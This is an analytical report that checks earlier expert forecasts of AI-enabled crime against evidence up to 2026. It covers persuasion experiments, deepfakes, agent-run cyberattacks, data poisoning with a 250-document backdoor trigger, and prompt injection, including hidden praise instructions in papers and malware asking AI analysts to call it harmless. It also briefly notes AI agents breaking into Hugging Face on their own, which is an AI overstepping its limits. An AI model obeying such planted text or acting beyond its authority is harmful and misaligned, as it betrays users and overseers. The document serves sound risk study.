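The first study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), matched AI models against human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a harmless topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

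| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The models were more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which claims were false. For a propagandist this is the most useful result in the paper,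 since it suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones if there are enough of them.

The AI was also better than human fundraisers at changing behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

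Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to an argument. They built a chatbot with the usual features and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

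Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the gap is that most people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Still, the secret instructions raised the share of people who met the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for each person whom the argument reached, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Limited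 exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the gap, and the remaining factor of five must have another cause.

Much of the rest is probably due to the weakness of the covert message. A remark dropped into a conversation about household budgets cannot contain dozens of claims. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about volume, one would expect a large difference.

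Timing also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while a covert remark might be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the average. That estimate is only suggestive, because users' own behaviour determined who was in the group. But open persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg's team questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 13 points to 2, and in the charity experiment it had disappeared.

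The two studies are therefore compatible. Chatbots are very persuasive when people argue with them, but few people do. In a week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. A company that pushed its users harder would also risk discovery, because even the restrained version in the experiment left users more inclined to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

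Neither experiment tested a deepfake or a fake news story, the threats the UCL delegates had in mind. Velez and colleagues also chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect in a heated election might be smaller still, though a company that trained its model to persuade might achieve more. In both the experiments and the record of covert operations, the bottleneck is attention, which is as scarce as it was even though AI has removed most of the cost of producing propaganda. The delegates rated the harm of AI-authored fake news above average, but there is so far little evidence that it affects opinions and votes enough to support that rating.

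### Trust in genuine evidence

Some experts think the main danger is that dishonest politicians can dismiss real recordings as fake, rather than that fakes will dupe people. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made this point in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, had said much the same in 2019 in MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after the ailing president appeared in a New Year video. Opponents called the video a deepfake because it was so stiff, but nobody has shown that it was one.

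Vaccari and Chadwick provide some experimental support. They showed versions of the Obama video to about 2,000 people in Britain, and it left more of them uncertain than deceived. Those who were uncertain then trusted news on social media less. But the study tested reactions to only one clip, and trusting social media a little less may be a sensible response to what people find there.

Others doubt that deception has become a side issue. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that a fake can damage a politician even among viewers who know it is fake, because it still leaves a bad impression. If she is right, labels and debunking will not undo the harm.

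Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, fears that voters will stop believing anything. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly observers' impressions, and trust in news was declining in many countries long before deepfakes. The difficulty of checking recordings is easier to document. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, found in 2026 that popular chatbots usually pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Voters therefore have few reliable tools for checking a suspicious recording or showing that a genuine one is real.

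### Extent and arrival of propaganda and ranking manipulation

| Crime | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AI-authored fake news | Repeated | Late (2024 to 2026) |
| Deepfakes of politicians | Repeated | Middle (2022 to 2023) |
| Exploiting ranking and recommendation systems | Repeated | Early (by 2021) |
| Planting propaganda in chatbots' sources | Isolated | Not yet |

Fake news is counted here by operation rather than by article. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) alone covers four covert influence operations, and the company's reports since 2024 cover well over ten in total, from several countries. Counting every article would raise the extent to "widespread". The arrival date depends partly on when companies began to publish such reports. A coder who included the junk-news sites that were already using chatbots to write articles for advertising money in 2023 would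 choose "middle" for the date.

Political deepfakes fall short of "widespread" because the known cases number in the hundreds. The $187 million does not change this because it is campaign spending, not victims' losses. The fakes of Zelensky, the Slovak party leader and DeSantis are among the better-known early cases. With those from other countries, the total for 2022 and 2023 is probably more than ten, though not by much.

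The code for ranking systems rests mainly on the UCL organisers' account of what people were doing in 2019. Unlawful manipulation may well be widespread, but the coding rules don't allow the code "widespread" because no official dataset separates such manipulation from ordinary marketing. Planting propaganda for chatbots is a new form of the same crime. It has its own row because the delegates could hardly have had it in mind, but the broader row is the right comparison for their ranking.

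## Cyberattacks with AI and attacks on AI systems

In July 2017 the security company Cylance polled 100 people at Black Hat, a hacking and security conference in Las Vegas. According to Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers would use AI in attacks within the next twelve months. No confirmed case became public in that time. The researchers who developed the Oxford scenarios knew of none in February 2018, and when Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol looked for cases in 2020, they found mostly demonstrations.

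The respondents were too early, by about five years if criminals' first use of chatbots in 2023 counts as an AI attack. How badly they did is hard to judge because Cylance reported no probabilities and didn't define an AI attack. An attack could also have been highly possible without happening, or have happened in secret. The result suited Cylance, which sold AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* mentioned when it covered the survey. The respondents' everyday worries held up better. Asked what kept them awake, 36% said phishing and 33% said attacks on critical infrastructure.

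The UCL delegates were more cautious two years later. They put learning-based cyberattacks, which would probe many systems at once, in the medium tier, partly because they were unsure that criminals could carry them out.

### From chatbots to automated intrusions

The organisers of the UCL workshop thought cyberattacks might use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Attackers used language models instead. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by mid-2025. Attackers had used chatbots to look up information, debug malicious code and write phishing messages, which sped up their work but gave them no new methods. OpenAI first reported in June 2025 that some attackers had begun to explore using models for the break-in itself.

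The extortionist who used Anthropic's coding agent against at least 17 organisations came to light two months later. In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 targets and broke into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding weak points, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People approved the next stage at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Claude also produced false results, including passwords that did not work.

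Two teams of criminologists read Anthropic's report very differently. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) stresses that the attackers only automated common, freely available tools, and cites critics who pointed to a high failure rate. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) presents the same report as an example of rigour, partly because Anthropic disclosed how Claude's fabrications had hindered the attackers. Neither reading makes the campaign a technical breakthrough; the change was in how much of the labour people could hand over to AI.

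Reports of such attacks multiplied in 2026. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns in October, and in one of them attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a tool that runs 44 AI agents, against targets in Japan. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked the same tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders reached subscriber records and planted programs for later access on three servers within 13 minutes.

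Google said in November that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that such tools give up stealth for speed. They can succeed without help, but they leave plenty of traces for investigators.

The case closest to what the delegates described has the weakest source. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), an article on a trade site for insurers, reports that hackers attacked more than 1,200 websites and that some successful break-ins cost them about $50. If the figures are right, roughly one attempt in twelve worked, and at that price an attacker can afford the failed attempts.

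Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have reasons to present small experiments as a major trend. Dupont and colleagues give an example from a university. A report from MIT's Sloan School of Management described 80% of ransomware as AI-enabled, and security professionals quickly debunked it.

Two governments, which have less to gain commercially from reporting attacks, have also reported cases. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These cases can't establish the overall success rate, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that works. The same month,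 India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were using AI to abuse companies' routine business processes and trigger unauthorised payments, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports.

The most complete count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published reports. It separates attacks in which AI only assisted a person from those in which AI carried out at least part of the attack.

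| Year | Reported attacks with AI | Attacks in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The database's editors consider AI use confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, and only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Growing interest in the subject must account for some of the rise in the total. It is a less convincing explanation for the last column's rise from zero to 45%, although journalists and companies probably prefer to write up more automated attacks. The database also lists 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, which is hard to reconcile with Google's "first" unless the two apply different standards.

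### What criminals discuss on underground forums

If AI had made hacking easy, hackers would probably talk about it. Hughes and colleagues published their study of underground forums in March 2026 and later extended it. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts by keyword and found 97,895 threads mentioning AI from the three years after ChatGPT's release. They used software to sort these threads by topic and read about 3,200 closely. One of the researchers looked through another 20,000. Digital Watch apparently summarised the same analysis.

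The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, one person could buy software that does the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants help more people enter cybercrime and save experts time, but the business stays much the same. The researchers found something closer to vibercrime, but with a smaller effect, because beginners gained little. Beginners were better off with the ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on ordinary software.

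The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no market for AI services to run botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out. When one user posted an AI-written method for hiding malware from antivirus software, another joked that such opponents would give a threat analyst little work to do. AI had caught on in trades that were already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

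Hughes and colleagues explain this by noting that most cybercrime relies on tools other people wrote years ago, so a shortage of programming skill was not holding it back. AI companies' safeguards also helped. By late 2024, users complained that tricks for getting around them usually stopped working within days.

The extension raised the total to 175,290 threads and moved the end date to 10 July 2026. From January, many forum members adopted Claude for programming, as legitimate developers did. Beginners still complained that they could get nothing useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished software with AI, then found that nobody would pay for it.

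Open forums attract many amateurs, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out state hackers and organised crime groups. Dupont and colleagues partly address this by including invitation-only forums. Their search for discussions of AI's malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, and they kept the 163 most relevant. They judged that participants in about a third of these showed a high level of technical skill.

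They still reach a similar conclusion, that criminal use of AI was experimental and looked more promising for fraud than for malware. Forum members mentioned 27 AI products made for criminals, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams. One programmer, who admitted he was probably trying to protect his own job, insisted that good malware still needed human expertise.

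Both studies could miss methods that work, because criminals have good reason to keep them secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers and tutorials normally appear soon after a useful method does, and they found hardly any. That argument is fair for methods that amateurs can buy, but weaker for those that a professional group keeps to itself.

The later evidence therefore limits the forum studies' conclusions but does not overturn them. Dupont's data end before the first largely automated intrusions became public, and Hughes's end before the reports of autumn 2026. Both studies are good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into hackers by the time their data end, but poor evidence about capable attackers, who seem to have benefited first. Hughes and colleagues wrote of "a small number of widely-reported cases", which no longer fits a year with at least 79 reports of AI doing attack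 work. But even 177 reported attacks are few compared with the ordinary break-ins of a single year, so AI may still have had little effect on hacking as a whole.

### Attacks without human supervision

In a passage that Happe and Cito quote, Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI was "not mature enough" for agents that attack without human supervision or help. They did not expect this to change in the near future.

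This was an accurate description of 2021. Happe and Cito trace how later research gradually made it less accurate. In July 2023, a prototype used a language model to gain full control of one deliberately vulnerable computer. In February 2024, another team's agents found and exploited flaws in websites. By early 2025, researchers had moved on to networks of many machines, including a realistic copy of a company's system, though results still varied a lot between runs.

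Criminals and spies were about two years behind the first prototype. The campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 still needed people to approve each stage, and Google's report of a fully automated attack came a year after that. The forecast thus held for at least four years, which is as much as "near future" can reasonably mean in this field, and it has now expired. (The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker behind them, so they are not a case of misuse.)

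Fully autonomous attacks are still uncommon. In 197 of the 289 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI only assisted a person. People often supervise even the more automated attacks. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters".

### Altered inputs and poisoned data

AI systems can also be the target. Around 2019, experts who worried about this mostly had two methods in mind. One was to alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained system misjudged it. Researchers had fooled face recognition with patterned glasses frames and road-sign recognition with stickers. In 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's AI-based antivirus program by adding text from a video game to them.

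These were all demonstrations, and criminals have seldom copied them, as far as anyone knows. Computing a subtle alteration takes effort, and cruder tricks usually work.

The other expected method was data poisoning, or tampering with the examples a system learns from. The delegates doubted that criminals could do it, but spammers had already tried. A Google researcher reported at least four large attempts in the winter of 2017–18 to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

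The delegates' reason for doubt, that trusted data sources are hard to alter, has also held up poorly, because developers now train large models on text and images from all over the web. In 2023 researchers calculated that they could have tampered with 0.01% of a well-known image collection for $60 by buying expired web addresses. In 2025 a team that included Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute planted a hidden trigger in language models with only 250 documents, which was enough for every model size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

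Yet documented attacks remain rare, so the delegates may have been right about the outcome for the wrong reason. An attacker who poisons training data must wait months for the next model and cannot be sure of the effect. Pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, such as those of the Pravda network, can affect its answers the same day.

### Hidden instructions and fake faces

A chatbot receives one stream of text containing its owner's instructions, the user's question and any web page or email it has to read, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. An attacker can therefore write a command into a page or message and wait for the chatbot to read it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and nobody has found a complete defence. The Morse code message sent to a trading bot in May 2026 was an example.

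Some people who hide instructions for AI systems are not conventional criminals. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them. Hughes and colleagues also cite reports of customers getting data or free services out of company chatbots, but they found almost no discussion of such attacks on the forums beyond links to news stories. The method is well known and easy to try, but ordinary cybercriminals did not seem to be making money from it by mid-2026.

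Criminals make money from fake faces. The delegates used "tricking face recognition" to mean attacks on software that identifies people by their faces, such as the software in phone locks and border gates. The most common target turned out to be the remote identity check, in which a new customer of a bank or lender holds up an identity card and looks into a phone camera. A fraudster with a stolen card can show the software an AI-made video of the cardholder instead of their own face.

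Prosecutors in Shanghai described an early case in 2021, in which two people bought photographs and personal data, animated the faces to pass a tax authority's check, and issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). In August 2023, Hong Kong police said that a gang with eight stolen identity cards had used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past face checks when applying for loans and bank accounts. The security company Group-IB later counted more than 1,100 attempts to use deepfakes in loan applications to one Indonesian institution.

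The delegates expected mostly small crimes. A single fraudulent loan is small, but the Shanghai case was not, and a fake identity can also be used to open accounts through which other criminals move stolen money. The academics in Mirsky's survey came closer by ranking biometric spoofing first, though they may have been thinking of scanners on office doors, while the usual victims are banks checking customers they have never met.

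### The need for inside knowledge

The delegates put the disruption of AI-controlled systems, such as those that run power supplies or traffic, in the high tier, although they thought attackers would usually need inside knowledge or access.

The belief that attackers would need inside knowledge was wrong for systems that accept input from strangers, because attackers can use trial and error instead. Anyone can apply for a bank account and try again with a better video, or email a company whose AI assistant reads incoming messages. The organisers had a hint of this in 2019, since their own briefing mentioned altered inputs that worked on systems whose inner workings the attacker had never seen.

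The belief holds up better where outsiders cannot reach the system. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was able to sabotage the training of an AI model because he worked there. The company dismissed him in 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan.

Control systems for essential services are mostly of this closed kind, and very few people have disrupted one through its AI. In the nearest case, in September 2022, attackers used the normal ordering process of the Russian taxi service Yandex to place fake orders that sent dozens of cars to the same part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. The delegates had imagined gridlock on a larger scale. The breaches of Swiss infrastructure operators do not count on present evidence, because the attackers used AI as a tool and nothing indicates that AI also ran the systems they attacked.

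### Markets, lockouts and filters

No case of market bombing, the use of AI-planned trades to do economic damage, is publicly known. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices, but its maker did not use trades to do it. Some forum members use bots to promote a cryptocurrency before they sell, which is ordinary fraud for profit. Nothing has contradicted the delegates' view that criminals would find market bombing very hard.

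By 2021 people on Instagram were offering online eviction (locking someone out of an online service) for a fee. The sellers filed false complaints until the platform suspended an account, and some then offered to restore it for a much higher fee. The delegates had expected eviction to pay mainly as part of extortion, as it did here. But the sellers relied on scripts and patience, and the only AI clearly involved was the platform's own automated moderation, which they deceived.

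The closest case to evading AI detection, which means deceiving the software that sifts evidence, is a piece of malware that the security company Check Point found in June 2025. It contained a message asking any AI that examined it to report that it was harmless, but the trick failed. Spammers and bot operators fool commercial filters every day, and Hughes and colleagues consider this one of the areas where AI has helped them most. Criminals who had hidden evidence from the police in this way would be unlikely to reveal it, so the lack of cases is poor evidence of how often it happens.

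### Codes for the seven crimes

Hidden instructions have a row of their own because no crime on the UCL list describes them.

| Crime | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Repeated | Late (2024 to 2026) |
| Data poisoning | Isolated | Not yet |
| Online eviction | Isolated | Not yet |
| Tricking face recognition | Repeated | Middle (2022 to 2023) |
| Market bombing | None | Not yet |
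| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Isolated | Not yet |
| Evading AI detection | Isolated | Not yet |
| Hidden instructions to chatbots | Repeated | Late (2024 to 2026) |

Cyberattacks are coded as falling in the late period whether any AI assistance counts or AI must carry out part of the attack itself. The known cases passed ten in 2024 under the first definition and in 2025 under the second.

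The date for face recognition is less certain. Under a strict reading, Hong Kong's 20 uses and the Shanghai case come from one country, and the evidence from elsewhere before 2024 is thinner. Firms that sell identity checks publish figures that would justify "widespread", but these firms count attempts on their own products and benefit from high numbers.

The code for online eviction would drop to "none" if the attacker had to use AI rather than deceive it. The code for evading detection would rise to "repeated" if getting past spam filters counted, but the delegates were rating attempts to escape investigation. The code for hidden instructions is based largely on the 17 research papers, and would probably be "isolated" if those were considered cheating rather than misuse.

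## Driverless vehicles, drones and robots

Four crimes on the UCL list require a machine that moves physically: driverless vehicles as weapons (high tier), autonomous attack drones and military robots (medium), and burglar bots (low). By December 2026 there was no publicly confirmed case of any of them, although attackers had killed many people with ordinary cars and human-piloted drones.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

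The delegates noted that terrorists already used vehicles in attacks, and that vehicles are easier to get than guns or explosives in most countries. They thought driverless cars would let one person carry out more of these attacks, though ordinary barriers would still work. According to Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group, the FBI had warned in a 2014 report, before the workshop, that autonomy would open up "ways for a car to be more of a potential lethal weapon".

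Nobody is known to have used a self-driving vehicle this way, even though such vehicles are now on the road. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Regulators' data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone (cited in Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Criminals have taken driverless rides, but as passengers. In January 2026, for example, a burglar used a Waymo as a taxi to leave a yoga studio in San Francisco.

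Vehicle attacks with human drivers continued. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) counts at least 99 terrorist vehicle attacks since 2006, which killed at least 270 people. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 324 attacks, including those with other motives, such as rage or mental illness. It records 27 attacks and 76 deaths in the nine months to July 2025. Just over half of those deaths came from one attack in Guangdong, China, by a man angry about his divorce settlement. Only eight of the 27 attacks were ideological. None of the attacks it describes involved a self-driving car.

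Their table, which covers attacks in 17 rich countries from 2013 to July 2025, can also be used to check the delegates' views on barriers.

| Place of attack | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Public gatherings | 32 | 129 |
| Pedestrianised streets | 14 | 64 |
| Ordinary streets | 59 | 50 |
| Elsewhere, such as outside buildings or at bus stops | 51 | 8 |

Gatherings and pedestrianised streets, where barriers are practical, account for 77% of the deaths but only 29% of the attacks. Without the 2016 Nice attack, which killed 86 people, their share of deaths would be 65%. Barriers can therefore prevent many of the worst attacks, as the delegates expected, but nobody can put them along every road. They also fail when someone has to open them. In Liverpool in May 2025, a driver apparently followed an ambulance into closed streets and injured more than 50 people. In the Mineta Transportation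 Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns*, Jenkins suggests that better protection at public events is one reason deaths have risen more slowly than attacks.

The absence of driverless attacks is weak evidence of how hard they would be, because driverless cars are still so rare. The United States had 85 vehicle rammings between 2013 and July 2025, about seven a year, and has roughly 290 million registered vehicles. If attackers chose vehicles at random, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis would be used in an attack about once every 10,000 years, and a fleet of 20,000 about once every 2,000 years. The high ranking therefore depended heavily on attackers preferring driverless cars to ordinary ones, or on driverless cars becoming far more common than they are.

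### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 a US soldier drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel to the entrance of the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the truck exploded, and seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack.

This case belongs with other uses of chatbots to plan violence, for which the UCL list has no entry. The soldier used AI for information and drove the truck himself, and a truck without software would have served him equally well. A search for incidents that combine AI, a vehicle and an explosion would find the case, and a careless coder might count it under driverless vehicles.

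Hours earlier, another attacker had killed 14 people in New Orleans with a pickup truck. Both men had rented electric vehicles through an app that connects drivers with private owners. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, warns that attackers can exploit both electric vehicles and rental apps of this kind. Technology had made the attacks easier by helping human drivers get vehicles.

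### Three kinds of drone

Reports of "drone attacks" cover machines with very different amounts of autonomy. Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drones' cameras. Others use satellite navigation to reach coordinates entered before take-off, so they need no pilot but cannot recognise what is at the destination. A third kind uses onboard AI to identify or follow a target. The delegates had this third kind in mind, since they expected onboard AI to let attackers coordinate drones and stay out of radio range.

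Armies have gone furthest in using onboard AI, and their strongest reason has been the war in Ukraine. Pilots still fly most attack drones there, but jamming often cuts the connection in the last seconds before impact. Some drones now carry software that then steers them towards a target the pilot has already marked. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked aircraft at Russian airbases with 117 drones hidden in trucks nearby. Pilots flew the drones over mobile networks, and the service said software continued the mission when a connection failed.

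Some reports also describe drones that select their own targets, but outsiders can rarely verify these reports. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that drones in Libya had pursued retreating fighters the year before and could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone on its own.

Armed groups and criminals have mostly used piloted drones. Mexico's defence ministry has counted hundreds of attacks since 2020 in which drug cartels dropped explosives from drones. In Colombia, a rebel faction brought down a police helicopter with a drone in August 2025, killing more than ten officers. Some cartel members reportedly volunteered in Ukraine to learn how to fly attack drones, which would suggest they wanted better piloting skills rather than drones that fly themselves.

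A few groups have sent drones to preset coordinates, as in January 2018, when 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. No criminal or terrorist attack is publicly confirmed to have used a drone that found its target with onboard AI. Such a case could go unnoticed, because investigators would have to recover the drone and examine its software to identify it.

### The Oxford forecasts for physical attacks

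The period Brundage and colleagues considered ended in February 2023, so their five physical scenarios can be compared with what had appeared by then.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described terrorists using commercial drones and driverless vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes. Drones did deliver explosives, though no driverless vehicle did, and the report itself noted that the Islamic State had already flown armed drones. In two other scenarios, one person launched many autonomous drones, and swarms of robots cooperated at machine speed. Neither is known to have happened outside military use and weapons tests.

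The remaining two forecasts were that weapons that aim themselves could let unskilled people carry out attacks, and that attackers could be far from the scene. The closest case was a state's killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist, with a machine gun on a parked truck in November 2020. The New York Times later reported that Israeli agents had fired the gun from another country, using software that corrected for the signal delay. The attack fits the forecast about distance but not the one about unskilled users, since it took a trained sniper and months of preparation.

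The report's reasoning has held up better than its scenarios. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that armed drones were a threat with or without AI, which fits what has happened in Mexico and Colombia. Four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they also said autonomous machines would be useful when signals were jammed. They were less optimistic about defences than the UCL delegates, who thought physical barriers would often stop drones. Soldiers in Ukraine have since hung nets over long stretches of road, but few cities could protect their streets this way.

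### Obstacles to a driverless attack

Gaining control of a driverless vehicle is harder than renting a truck, which an attacker with a driving licence can do in an afternoon. The largest driverless fleets belong to companies, and passengers can choose the destination but cannot steer. Self-driving cars are also built to avoid people, so an attacker who wanted to hit a crowd would have to defeat that part of the software, which is much harder than booking a ride. A car could carry a bomb on an ordinary journey without that step, but the booking would leave account, payment and location data.

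The company can then intervene, because Waymo's cars have cameras inside and staff can contact passengers or have a car stop. Los Cerritos Community News' *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped and waited for police because two teenagers were allegedly drinking in it. Police1's *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun* (2026) reports a similar stop in San Francisco, after which officers found a rifle in the car. These cases show that a company can notice trouble and end a ride, but not that it could stop a car whose software someone else controlled, because an intruder might block the command. Police also cannot always identify a passenger from records. Months after the yoga studio burglary, they still had no suspect, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026).

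Overcoming these obstacles would take money, time and specialists, and each additional person involved could talk to the police. Large organisations could manage this, but most people who ram crowds act alone, many with little planning.

### The substitution argument

Even an attacker who could overcome these obstacles would need a reason to do so. According to the substitution argument, attackers who already have a method that works adopt a new one only if it costs less, if the old one stops working, or if the new one offers something they want and cannot otherwise get. Experts can easily overlook this when they judge a threat by whether a technology could do harm, without comparing it with what the attacker would do instead.

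Criminals have simpler alternatives for several of the crimes in this group. A rented truck can serve the same purpose as a hijacked robotaxi. A cartel can train a drone pilot more easily than it can develop software that recognises soldiers. Burglars who want the keys inside a front door reach through the letterbox with a hook or magnet on a rod, which is cheaper than a robot and less likely to get stuck. Hackers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes in 2024 and used them to shout insults and chase a dog, but no burglary by robot is publicly known.

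Ukraine is the best test of this argument, because jamming there did stop radio control from working. Armies then began to pay for autonomy, but they also began to use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Jamming does not affect the cable, and these drones need no AI. If criminals also turn to autonomy only when older methods fail, they will adopt autonomous drones first where police or soldiers jam their radios, and even there only if cable is not good enough.

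Jenkins and Butterworth's work suggests a serious objection, which is that a driverless car would remove the attacker's risk of dying in the attack. Of the 350 people who took part in the rammings in their database, 96 died, or about 27%. They think this risk may explain why rammings have not multiplied as aircraft hijackings did around 1970. No hijackers died in 1968 or 1969, but 21 of 120 died in 1972, and hijackings then fell steeply. If fear of death keeps some people from ramming crowds, driverless cars could lead to more attacks.

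The comparison is suggestive, but passenger screening began in the United States in January 1973, so the fall had at least one other cause. People who want to kill from a distance can already use a parked bomb or a piloted drone. The objection is strongest for someone without access to explosives who cannot fly a drone, but that person is also unlikely to be able to take control of a robotaxi.

### Changes possible before 2034

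Limited access is the obstacle most likely to weaken. Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that several companies are competing with Waymo, and not all of them will protect their systems equally well. If private buyers can own fully driverless cars, an attacker could tamper with one at home for months. AI agents that break into computer systems could reduce the need for specialists. Brundage and colleagues also warned that when many robots run the same software, one flaw can affect all of them at once. Such an attack would be rare, but it could do harm on the scale the delegates feared.

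Remote shutdown should remain effective for company fleets as long as the company controls the connection. It would be less useful against a private car whose owner had cut the connection.

Cost is the weaker obstacle for drones. Because of the war, a large industry now makes guidance software and cheap parts, and many thousands of people know how to use them. Some of this technology and expertise will probably reach criminals before 2034. Armed groups that face jamming have a reason to want autonomous drones, so attacks with them seem the most likely of the four crimes to appear by then.

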